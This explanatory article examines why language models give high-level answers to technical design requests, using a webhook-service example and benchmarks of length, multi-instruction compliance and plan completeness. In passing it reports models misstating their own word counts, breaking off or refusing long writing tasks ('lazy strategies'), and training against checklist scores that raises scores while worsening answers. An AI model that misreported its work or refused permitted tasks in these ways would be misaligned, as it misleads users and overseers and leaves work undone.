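# Why language models give high-level answers to technical requests, and how to get implementation detail

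## What counts as a coarse technical answer, and how detail is measured

Engineers and researchers ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for designs, plans and working programs. Sometimes the answer is coarse, meaning that it names the parts of a solution but omits decisions that somebody has to make before building it. Whether a coarse answer is a bad one depends on what the user needed it for.

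In *Why is ChatGPT not providing detailed responses?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, vrm9414 described asking for a fleshed-out presentation for two weeks and getting "an outline that is relatively useless". This is one example of the complaint, and it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people who get good answers have little reason to post.

### One request, twelve decisions

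A webhook is a message that one company's server sends to another's when something happens, such as a payment going through. If the receiving server is down or slow, the sender has to try again. Suppose a developer asks a model to design a service that delivers webhooks to customers and retries failed deliveries. The design should cover delivery, retries, duplicates, storage and security, in enough detail for a team to build it.

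The team will face at least the twelve decisions below. Numbers such as 200 or 429 are status codes that web servers send in their replies. Codes from 200 to 299 (written 2xx) mean success, 4xx codes indicate a problem with the request, and 5xx codes indicate a problem with the receiving server.

| | Decision | One reasonable choice | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timeout | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
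| 2 | Replies that count as success | Any 2xx code | Only 200 |
| 3 | Content of a retry | The data as it stood at the event | The current data |
| 4 | Ordering | No guarantee | One event at a time per customer |
| 5 | Failures worth retrying | Timeouts, network errors, 408, 425, 429, 5xx | Every failure |
| 6 | Retry schedule | Waits of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes | Random waits under a ceiling that doubles |
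| 7 | When to give up | After 5 attempts | After three days |
| 8 | What happens then | The customer can request the event again | The service switches the customer's address off |
| 9 | Duplicate handling | One identifier per event, constant across retries | Separate identifiers for event and delivery |
| 10 | Storage | Same database as the event's source, for 30 days | Separate queue, until delivery |
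| 11 | Signature check | Code computed from the message and a shared secret | Public-key signature |
| 12 | Protection against replayed messages | Reject anything over 5 minutes old | Remember identifiers and reject repeats |

Companies that run webhook services choose different retry policies and timeouts. Shopify retries eight times over four hours (*Updates to webhook retry mechanism*), while Stripe retries for up to three days (*Manage webhook endpoints*). GitHub does not retry failed deliveries automatically, and its self-hosted product waits 30 seconds for a reply (*Handling failed webhook deliveries*). GitHub's public site waits 10 seconds. Probo treats most 4xx replies as immediate failures and does not retry them (*Webhook Delivery and Recovery*). Messages can also arrive out of order. Fourthwall's customers, for example, can receive notice that an order was updated before notice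 that it was created (*Limitations*).

Implementers have no common default to fall back on. *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2026), a draft proposal for an Internet standard, gives this as the reason for proposing one: every sender publishes its own retry policy and failure classification, and every receiver has to adapt.

Now suppose the model returns this:

> The service accepts events through an API and stores them durably. A pool of workers sends each event to the customer's endpoint as an HTTP POST request and treats any 2xx reply within ten seconds as success. The workers retry temporary failures with exponential backoff and set aside events that keep failing for later review. Idempotency keys let customers discard duplicates. The service signs every payload so that receivers can verify its origin, and it encrypts all traffic. Logging, monitoring and alerting keep the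 system reliable as volume grows.

Nothing in it is wrong, and an experienced engineer would nod along. But it settles only the timeout and the success codes. An idempotency key is an identifier for spotting repeats, and the answer doesn't say whether it belongs to the event or to the delivery. (Shopify's *Delivery structure* has one of each.)

"Exponential backoff" means waits that grow by a constant factor, which isn't precise enough to code. Panke's draft gives a common version in which the wait before retry *n*, counting from zero, is a random time between zero and min(cap, base × 2ⁿ). The base is often 1 second, and the cap is usually between 60 and 600 seconds. The waits before ten retries add up to an average of about two and a half minutes with a 60-second cap, and about eight and a half with a 600-second cap. "Retries with growing waits" describes both of these schedules and Stripe's,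 but if a service stops after ten retries, a customer whose server is down for an hour can lose events under either cap, while Stripe would still be retrying two days later.

### Length, coverage and settled decisions

That answer is 89 words long. Its coverage, the share of the requested parts it addresses at all, is five out of five. It settles two of the twelve decisions.

A decision is settled when the answer states it precisely enough that two competent implementers would build the same thing. The test comes from *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of gaps in research-method descriptions. *IdeaAMBIG* classifies a description as not ready if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the core method, with no evidence of which one the author intended.

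An open decision can take two forms, which *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines for mobile-network standards. The paper treats a protocol as a machine that moves from state to state as messages arrive. There is a gap if the text gives no next state for some message, and a fork if it permits two or more. The webhook answer has a gap at ordering, which it never mentions, and a fork at the retry schedule, where many schedules fit the words. A gap needs a new rule and a fork needs a tighter one, but a request for "more detail" doesn't tell the model which repair to make.

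A longer answer may settle more or fewer decisions than a shorter one. In about sixty words of delivery rules, aviowiki's *Delivery and retries* fixes the success codes, a 30-second timeout, waits of 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes, a limit of five attempts, and a final "permanently failed" state. The rules settle five of the twelve decisions in two-thirds of the length, although they leave out duplicates and security.

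At the other extreme, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemist's question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst. The hard part was setting the field's direction when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces) long, but most of it covered software syntax and general background, and only a few sentences dealt with the direction.

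### When an overview is the right answer

A manager deciding whether to build the webhook service or buy one needs a paragraph and a price, and twelve settled decisions would get in the way. *Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, 2026) describes designers of large computer networks who leave out detail on purpose. An architect choosing between two methods of controlling congestion may ask only whether either needs a special kind of switch, because other details wouldn't change the choice.

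A specification meant for building can still leave some details open. Ma and colleagues don't require it to specify routine engineering details or choices that it explicitly leaves to the implementer. Standards committees also leave some choices open on purpose, and these are easy to mistake for errors. When Dang and colleagues had frontier models search whole specifications for errors without a structured method, about a third of the reported problems were choices of this kind.

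The model may also lack the facts needed for a detailed answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies deliberate vagueness as a way to make long answers more reliable. When the model has no information about the customers' servers, asking how fast they respond is better than inventing a timeout. But the developer in the example said that a team would build from the answer, and two decisions out of twelve are too few for that.

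### How a chat model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The answer ends when the software picks a special end token or reaches a length limit the developer has set. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input tends to give the same output.

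The model's input for each answer includes the conversation history, meaning the earlier user messages and the model's own answers. It also includes the system instruction, a text that the product's developer places before the conversation and users often can't see. Either can affect how much the model writes. The history matters most for follow-ups, some of which the model answers by repeating its earlier text unchanged.

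The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards, which are scores for answers. The scores may come from people, from a model trained to predict people's preferences, or from a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria. Training makes the model's answers more like the ones that score well, including in length. A faulty measure of detail therefore affects more than research papers, because a developer who uses it as a reward trains the fault into the model.

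### Measuring detail

Word and token counts are exact and easy to compute, but they don't measure content. In the forum thread, a user who replied to vrm9414 had asked for 150 words in each speaking note. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 50 to 70, and OpenAI's o1 models wrote around 150. GPT-4o fell short of the request, but we can't tell from the word counts whether the longer notes were more useful.

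Keyword matching checks whether expected terms appear. The webhook answer would score well because it contains "retry", "backoff", "idempotency" and "sign", but so would a sentence telling the team to work out its own backoff policy. Scores also depend heavily on how strict the match is. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) had models list the unstated decisions in generated code and compared their lists with a reference. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and drops for wrong or missed entries. The best score with open models was 0.816, and it fell to 0.66 when Wu also required each entry to name the same design decision as the reference.

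Checklists, often called rubrics, break a good answer into items that a grader ticks off one by one. They measure coverage well, but combining the items into a single score causes problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the checklist score changed. Naming one more concrete item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

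Training a small model on that kind of score raised its checklist coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long, and shortening them by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria. Medicine may be a harsh case, since model judges that saw no checklist preferred the trained model for writing and dialogue. Still, the weakness carries over easily to engineering, where mentioning monitoring can score as high as giving a retry schedule.

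Coverage scores are also subjective when people assign them, so a score from one grader may be unreliable. In *SparkMe* (2026), three people scored the coverage of 100 sets of interview notes on a five-point scale, and all three gave the same score for only 39 of them.

Model judges, language models that grade other models' answers, are cheap enough to run on thousands of texts. One, however, gave the 12,000-token chemistry answer 9.26, while humans gave it 5.87. Chen and colleagues tested 32 combinations of judge and grading setup on long texts and found a mean accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two answers. Model judges may also be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares a model judge with researchers on whether sources support the claims in long reports. In 85% of their disagreements, the judge passed a claim that the researcher had not accepted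 as fully supported.

Evidence is mixed on whether model judges reward length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. Three of five judges preferred the padded version, one was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length preference in 21 judges, but it tested this on a single benchmark and cautions against generalizing. Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, while two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. This preference is a problem when judging technical plans, because headings and bullet points make an overview look like a specification.

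Expert review can distinguish types of error that a single score would combine. Sahu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro describe the properties and requirements of 11 software systems and compared the result with a human expert's version. The model and the expert agreed on 11 properties. The model got 20 wrong and missed 22, but it also found 14 correct ones that the expert had left out, so one expert's list is an incomplete answer key. A reviewer who knows the field well may also mentally fill a gap in the text without noticing it.

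Building from the plan removes that risk because code can't leave a decision open, but whoever writes the code may make the decision without saying so. Wu examined 180 programs that models wrote from loose requests and found an average of 3.8 unstated decisions in each. One model, asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, wrote code that returned their positions instead of their values, and an empty list if no pair existed. Such code can pass its tests and still not do what the user meant, so one working build is weak evidence that the plan was complete.

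Comparing two independent builds comes closest to the definition of a settled decision. Dang and colleagues tested two separately written 5G systems on the ambiguities they had found, and 60 of 197 made the systems behave differently. In one case, a valid message with an out-of-date session number closed one session on the first system but cut the device's whole connection on the second. The method takes a lot of work, and it can miss open decisions because two teams with the same habits may fill a gap in the same way. When the builds differ, somebody still has to check whether the specification's writers left that choice open on purpose.

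## Tests that count what long and many-part answers leave out

Building the same plan twice is too slow for comparing dozens of models on thousands of requests, so researchers who want that scale count things a program can check, such as words, sections and required terms. These counts can prove that an answer is missing something, but they are much weaker evidence that it is complete.

### Asking for a given length

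*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests that specify a length. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, cover open questions, summaries of long texts, reasoning problems, and creative writing, which here includes technical reports. Each task was given with ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters, in Chinese), and each length was worded three ways (exactly, at most, or at least that many), for a total of 10,800 requests.

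The basic measure is the length deviation, LD:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

Averages of LD can hide errors, because an answer that is half too long cancels one that is half too short. The benchmark therefore converts each deviation into a length score, LS, between 0 and 100. For exact targets the formulas are:

- LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short
- LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

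If a request is for 4,096 words and the model writes 2,048, LD is −0.5 and the score is 100 × e^(−2.5), or about 8. If the model writes 6,144 words, LD is +0.5 and the score is about 37. Short answers lose more because a reader can delete surplus text more easily than supply what is missing. Even an answer only 18% short scores about 40.

o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had the highest average score across all exact targets, at 75.4, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. Long targets were the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37 as the target rose from 256 to 2,048 words, and no model consistently scored above 40 at targets of 4,096 words or more. Models missed long targets mostly by writing too little. GPT-4o scored 97.0 when the instruction was "at most" and 72.6 when it was "at least", and a model that writes little satisfies "at most" automatically.

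Output limits explain only a few of these failures. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the model's advertised maximum if that was lower. Only seven models reached the target, even when counting just the longest tenth of each model's answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models hit their output limits, but the other models that fell short stopped well before theirs.

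Some of the shortfall may be appropriate, because a reasoning problem rarely needs 8,192 words, and a model that stops once it has solved the problem arguably serves the user better than one that pads its answer. But the models also had trouble with long targets in creative writing, which has no such natural stopping point.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how accurately models report the length of their answers, by asking each one to add a word count at the end. Models tended to exceed short targets and underreport their word counts, and to fall short of long targets and overreport them. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported counts that matched the instruction even when its text didn't. So a model's statement that it has written the full length is poor evidence that it has, at least for models of that period. Reasoning models, which write working notes before they answer, can do a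 bit better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer in its notes, counted the words and revised, but this only partly corrected the length of short answers and failed on long ones.

Sometimes the models seemed to avoid the task altogether by breaking off early, refusing, or claiming to be unable to write so much. Zhang and colleagues call these "lazy strategies". They became much more common above 4,096 words, and at 8,192 they made up more than 10% of answers on average. The experiment can't establish that laziness was the motive, but a user who asks for a very long document may still get only a fragment of one.

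Refusals also appeared in a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training can't be the only cause and that pre-training contributes. This is reasonable, but text from the web may contain answers by earlier chatbots, so a base model could have learned to refuse from assistants that did have post-training.

Counting sections comes closer than counting words to identifying which parts of a document are missing. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked for documents of 100 sections, or about 20,000 words, and ran each request five times. GPT-4o mini averaged seven sections and 959 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections and about 176 words, with almost no variation between runs, so trying again would have produced a similarly short answer. Yet a model judge gave the two models' stories 87% and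 89% for content. A judge that grades only the text it receives can overlook the more than 90 missing sections.

### Newer models write much more

Those models are now old, and newer ones can produce far longer texts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of machine-written text, had several generations of GPT models write very long documents in parts. Essays averaged about 36,000 characters with GPT-3.5 and 313,000 with GPT-5.

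The most relevant recent figures come from *MA-Bench* (2026), which has models write operational plans. Most runs have a 3,000-word limit, and the benchmark cuts off anything beyond it.

| Model | Word limit | Average words written | Plans that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,000 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3,000 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,000 | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
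| GPT-6 Astra | None | 7,084 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,000 | 2,111 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5,898 | – |

(A content filter ended nine of Fable 5.1's plans, which probably pulls its average down.)

With no limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote plans of 5,794 to 8,728 words, so a current model can write at the lengths where the 2025 models fell short. The two Claude models often ran over the limit. Readers can lose content this way too, as they did with the last several hundred words of Opus 5's answer. GPT-6 Astra kept to the limit by writing about a third of what it would otherwise have written. We can't tell from the word counts whether the missing two-thirds was padding or decisions.

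Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. Raising it from low to high only slightly lengthened GPT-6 Astra's plans, from 2,260 words to 2,375, but lengthened Claude Sonnet 5's from 1,584 to 2,321.

Models also differ a lot in how much they write for the same task. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from work and daily life, answers by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23,679 characters, compared with 12,264 for Claude Opus 5 and 7,576 for Claude Opus 4.8. Whether someone finds AI answers too short may therefore depend on which model they use.

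Stories with a requested length, unlike the uncapped plans, test whether models can write to that length. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LongBench-Write, which asks for texts of 500 to more than 10,000 words. The benchmark's length score penalizes answers that are too short more than answers that are too long (*LARFT*, 2026). Four frontier models scored between 83 and 88 out of 100, while smaller and open models scored between 54 and 92. In a separate test with stories of up to 12,000 words, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, kept its quality scores up only by falling further below the requested length as that length increased.

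These results suggest that the strongest models have mostly overcome the severe shortfall of 2025 at lengths of several thousand words, but that many smaller models still have it. The tasks and scoring formulas differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the improvement can't be measured in points.

### Many requirements in one request

A long answer can still skip things the user asked for. If a model meets each of ten requirements with probability 0.9, and the failures are independent, it meets nine on average but has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of meeting all ten. So an average coverage of 90% can mean that only about one answer in three is complete. For a 90% chance of meeting all ten, the model would have to meet each one with a probability of about 0.99.

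This product rule assumes that the requirements succeed or fail independently. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the model meets the full set 90% of the time. This can happen when one mistake has several consequences. If every answer fails exactly one requirement, with the failures spread evenly across the ten, the model still meets each requirement 90% of the time but never meets all ten in one answer. This can happen when requirements compete for limited space.

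Keno Harada called the problem the "curse of instructions" in 2024. A follow-up, *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), tested older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models got the same writing task with one to ten instructions and the same coding task with one to six, and a program checked whether they followed each instruction.

When Harada and colleagues applied the product rule by multiplying success rates from single-instruction requests, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used each instruction's success rate in requests that contained all ten, the error was 2 points. The individual rates fall, sometimes sharply, as requests get longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, and in 2% when there were five others. The programs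 still passed their functional tests at about the same rate, so a user who only ran the code wouldn't have noticed that the line-length rule was broken.

The score also depends on the grader. With five instructions, the program passed 57% of answers as meeting all of them, while GPT-4o passed 82%. GPT-4o's overestimate was even larger with more instructions.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A request might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of meeting every requirement fell below 50% when a request had seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below 50% at three requirements or fewer.

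Failures in these essays were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of requirements. The exceptions were requirements with an obvious link. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences failed every requirement that depended on the sentence count. An earlier version of Vasileva's paper also tested models that select objects in images. The correlation there was 0.89, and a model that misread the picture tended to fail every requirement.

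Technical designs probably have more of this coupling than short essays do. In the webhook service, an answer that doesn't specify what its identifiers refer to also leaves duplicate handling unspecified, and perhaps protection against replayed messages too. Coupling would make complete answers more common than the product rule predicts, but it would also make the bad answers worse, because they would tend to have several gaps at once.

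Averages over many models can mislead in a similar way. In Vasileva's results for requests with eight requirements, models met about 41% of the individual requirements on average and all eight in 5.7% of answers. Multiplying the average rate across the eight requirements (0.41⁸) gives 0.08%, about seventy times too low. This is probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy requirements with hard ones. The product rule needs rates for one model and for the particular requirements in the request.

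Test settings can also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer. Allowing five attempts per request improved results only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail on the same requests each time.

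### Five thousand keywords

Models do much better when the requirements are simpler. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of exact words, from 10 words up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. As the lists grew, models mostly failed by leaving words out, and only occasionally by using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 150 to 200 words on the list, they were also more likely to miss those near the end, so putting the important items first may help a little.

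A year later these numbers were out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun in which newer models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, then lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 dipped at 4,000 words but still included about 99% at 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000.

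Some of the failures at the extremes resemble the early stopping and refusals of 2025. GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report, then broke off with a message that the request was too large to complete. A coherent business report with 4,000 compulsory words is an unreasonable request. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

GPT-5.5 can handle 5,000 requirements in one test and struggle with seven in the other partly because the tests are scored differently. Arize reports the share of required words included. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, so it would fail Vasileva's all-or-nothing standard. The requirements also differ in difficulty, because a word needs to appear only once, while a count depends on the whole text. Across all of Vasileva's tests, models included the required words 80% of the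 time but produced the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time.

A request for a technical design is harder than either, because its requirements concern meaning. Vasileva deliberately left out anything a program couldn't verify, such as coherence or factual accuracy, and Arize acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions. The webhook answer contained the expected words but left most decisions open. Asking for 3,000 words wouldn't guarantee a retry schedule either. A developer could write the schedule into the request and check that the answer repeats it, but then the developer has made the decision instead of the model.

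### Too long and still incomplete

Engineers' judgments of real answers measure the problem more directly. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,246 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, such as Verilog and VHDL, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. It sampled 363 of these questions, each with an answer that the person asking had marked as accepted. One of four models (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1) wrote a new answer to each question, and 19 hardware engineers compared the new answers with the accepted ones.

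| Engineers' judgment | Accepted human answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant in its main content | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded with unneeded background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Easier to read (6.6% were ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

Despite the extra material, 49.0% of the models' answers did not fully cover the accepted answer: 41.3% covered part of it and 7.7% missed it completely. The engineers still found the models' answers easier to read more often than not, so a user's first impression may not reliably show whether an answer is complete.

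The 49.0% isn't an error rate because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the accepted answer may not be the only good one, and a model that proposes a different working fix would count as incomplete. The engineers had only one to three years of experience, and they could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their ratings. Only one engineer rated each question, although a second rater who checked a subset agreed about 91% of the time. These limitations make the exact percentages less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference in redundancy.

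The redundancy that the engineers reported was often a list of alternative solutions where the human expert had picked one. Listing three ways to fix a circuit makes an answer longer and may cover the question well, but an engineer building from it still has to choose between them. Answers to questions that asked the model to write new hardware code, the category closest to a design request, were the most redundant and padded, and they matched the accepted answers least well.

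Hu and colleagues then built a system in which several copies of a model cut the surrounding text and debate which solutions to keep. It reduced the number of solutions per answer by 37% and the background material by 31%. Agreement with the accepted answers stayed the same or rose slightly, so the removed material had added little to the answers' completeness.

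## Expert review and execution of model-written technical plans

The hardware engineers in Hu and colleagues' study could compare each answer with one that had already solved the problem. A new design or research plan has no such accepted answer, so an expert has to read it closely or try to carry it out. This takes far longer than counting words, but it tests more directly whether the plan is useful.

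### Reviewers' complaints about vague proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers each write a proposal for a project on prompting, or changing a model's instructions to get better results. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored the proposals in 298 reviews without knowing which came from the model.

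The model and the human writers filled in the same template, which encouraged detail by including fields for the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the human proposals had lost no content.

Reviewers scored the model's ideas higher than the human ideas for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but the difference in feasibility could be chance.

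Si and colleagues list seven common failings in the model's ideas, and the first is vagueness about implementation. One proposal had a step called "Constellation Formation", and a reviewer asked, "how do we do the weighted sum?" Another relied on the model to come up with defensive strategies but didn't explain how to prompt it for them. One reviewer couldn't answer a question on the review form because the idea was "too general and vague". The model's proposals had this problem even though they were longer than the human ones, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902.

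The study has no count of these complaints. Claude 3.5 grouped the reviewers' comments, the researchers checked the groups, and the paper quotes examples. The examples show that experts found some of the proposals too vague to assess, but not how many proposals this affected or whether human proposals drew the same complaint less often.

Reading a proposal is also an unreliable way to judge it. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas belonged at the top and which at the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores barely correlated with feasibility scores (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

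### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, with no indication of who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects.

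| Average score (out of 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance.

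Missing detail probably explains little of the fall. The researchers could not substantially change the proposed method, but they could change or add experimental details, and they had to record every change. If the model's ideas had been much less complete, the researchers should have had to add much more to them, but they made 3.1 changes per model idea and 2.9 per human idea. They filled in prompt details 13 times for the 19 human ideas and 7 times for the 24 model ideas, and technical settings 7 times for each group. They also spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), whereas we'd expect them to spend more if they had to invent more of the work themselves.

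Only one project ended because the idea was too vague. The researcher had to make up parts of the method to get it to work at all, so Si and colleagues stopped the project and left it out of the results. The results therefore omit the worst case of missing detail, but one project can't account for the difference between the groups.

Some of the model's plans were specific but too expensive. Six of them called for people to rate the results, and the researchers replaced the raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these plans had impressed reviewers partly because it included ratings from native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticized the finished project for lacking them. Even without these six, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that changes to the ideas explain only a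 small part of the fall. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked or had to guess at.

Vagueness could still have contributed by raising the first set of scores. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine how the project would turn out, and some wrote that their scores assumed the experiments would succeed. A vague proposal makes it easier to imagine a good outcome. The study can't test this, because nobody rated how detailed each proposal was before the work began.

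The researchers' expertise may also have hidden some gaps. They had published about 15 papers each on average, and a beginner working from the same proposal might have got stuck.

### Finding the gap in a method description

Ma and colleagues study missing detail directly with *IdeaAMBIG*, a benchmark of 660 descriptions of machine-learning methods. Each description fails the two-implementers test because of one omission, ambiguity or contradiction. Unlike PaperBench, which has models replicate published research, IdeaAMBIG evaluates a description before anyone builds from it.

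Of these gaps, 163 are real. In 121 cases, someone working with a published method found a choice that the paper or its code page left open and raised it on GitHub, where the discussion settled it. The other 42 come from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper. Ma and colleagues created the remaining 497 gaps, each by changing or removing one detail in a complete description. Of these descriptions, 139 come from the projects in the execution study.

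The real gaps therefore come from published research papers, and most of the benchmark's results measure how well models find gaps in other people's work, not how often they leave gaps in their own.

One real case describes a network that scores each of an item's neighbors and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The description leaves out an intermediate step that multiplies negative scores by 0.2. Two neighbors with scores of 1 and −1 get weights of about 0.77 and 0.23 with this step, and 0.88 and 0.12 without it. Two implementers could easily build different networks from the same description, and both networks would run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 13 models tested, judged the description ready to implement.

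The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model judges whether a description is ready to implement. In the second, it has to find the gap in an incomplete description. In the third, it is told the gap and writes a question, or an instruction to look something up, that would resolve it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on all three. Ma and colleagues also gave the tasks to two machine-learning researchers, and a third settled their disagreements.

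| Score out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol, real gaps | Researchers, real gaps | GPT-5.6 Sol, created gaps | Researchers, created gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging readiness | 67.5 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 95.0 |
| Finding the gap | 9.6 | 52.0 | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| Resolving a known gap | 80.6 | 90.0 | 96.2 | 97.0 |

The researchers saw only 50 real and 50 created gaps, so their scores are rough. But the difference in finding gaps is too large for the small sample to matter much. Experts also missed many of the real gaps, so a plan that an expert has approved may still have gaps.

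A model's judgment of whether a plan is ready to build is weak evidence. In a test with real gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones. Only 1.5% of its answers combined the right verdict with a fully sound explanation.

### Why 9.6% is too low

The 9.6% is a strict score because a model had to describe the right gap, choose its type from three options and choose its category from ten. The benchmark averages the success rates of the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Counting all 163 real cases equally, GPT-5.6 Sol described the right gap in 16.0% and also chose the right type and category in only 4.3%.

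When Ma and colleagues then removed the labels from the request and asked only for a description of the gap, the share of correct descriptions rose from 16.0% to 40.5%. Neither figure depends on whether the labels are correct, so having to produce them made the descriptions worse. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the model may have settled on a category too early and then looked for a gap to fit it. Harada and colleagues similarly found that success on one instruction falls when the request contains others.

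The 40.5% figure is more useful because someone checking a plan has no reason to ask for category labels. The model still missed the known gap in about three out of five cases.

Its wrong answers in the labeled version were specific. In 66.3% of cases it named a different problem, and in another 17.8% it named a neighboring one. Some of these could have been genuine gaps that the benchmark counted as errors. But two annotators had checked every description for rival gaps, and in 94.5% of cases they found that the intended gap was valid, the most important one and the only one of its kind. A third researcher then reviewed the doubtful cases. The scoring also adds some noise, because another model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether two descriptions referred to the same gap, and it agreed with human judges 86% of the time.

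More attempts helped only a little. When GPT-5.6 Sol made five attempts at each description, again with labels, at least one attempt named the right gap in 23.3% of cases. When it chose the best of its five answers, it was right 8.0% of the time, less often than with a single attempt.

A coarse plan usually has several gaps, as the webhook answer did. Ma and colleagues tested whether a model could find more than one by combining two created gaps in one description, for 50 pairs of gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol could list any number of problems. It found at least one of the two gaps in 64% of cases but both in only 8%. So if a user asks a model what is missing from a plan and it names a real problem, there may well be others it hasn't found.

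### When the model knows what is missing

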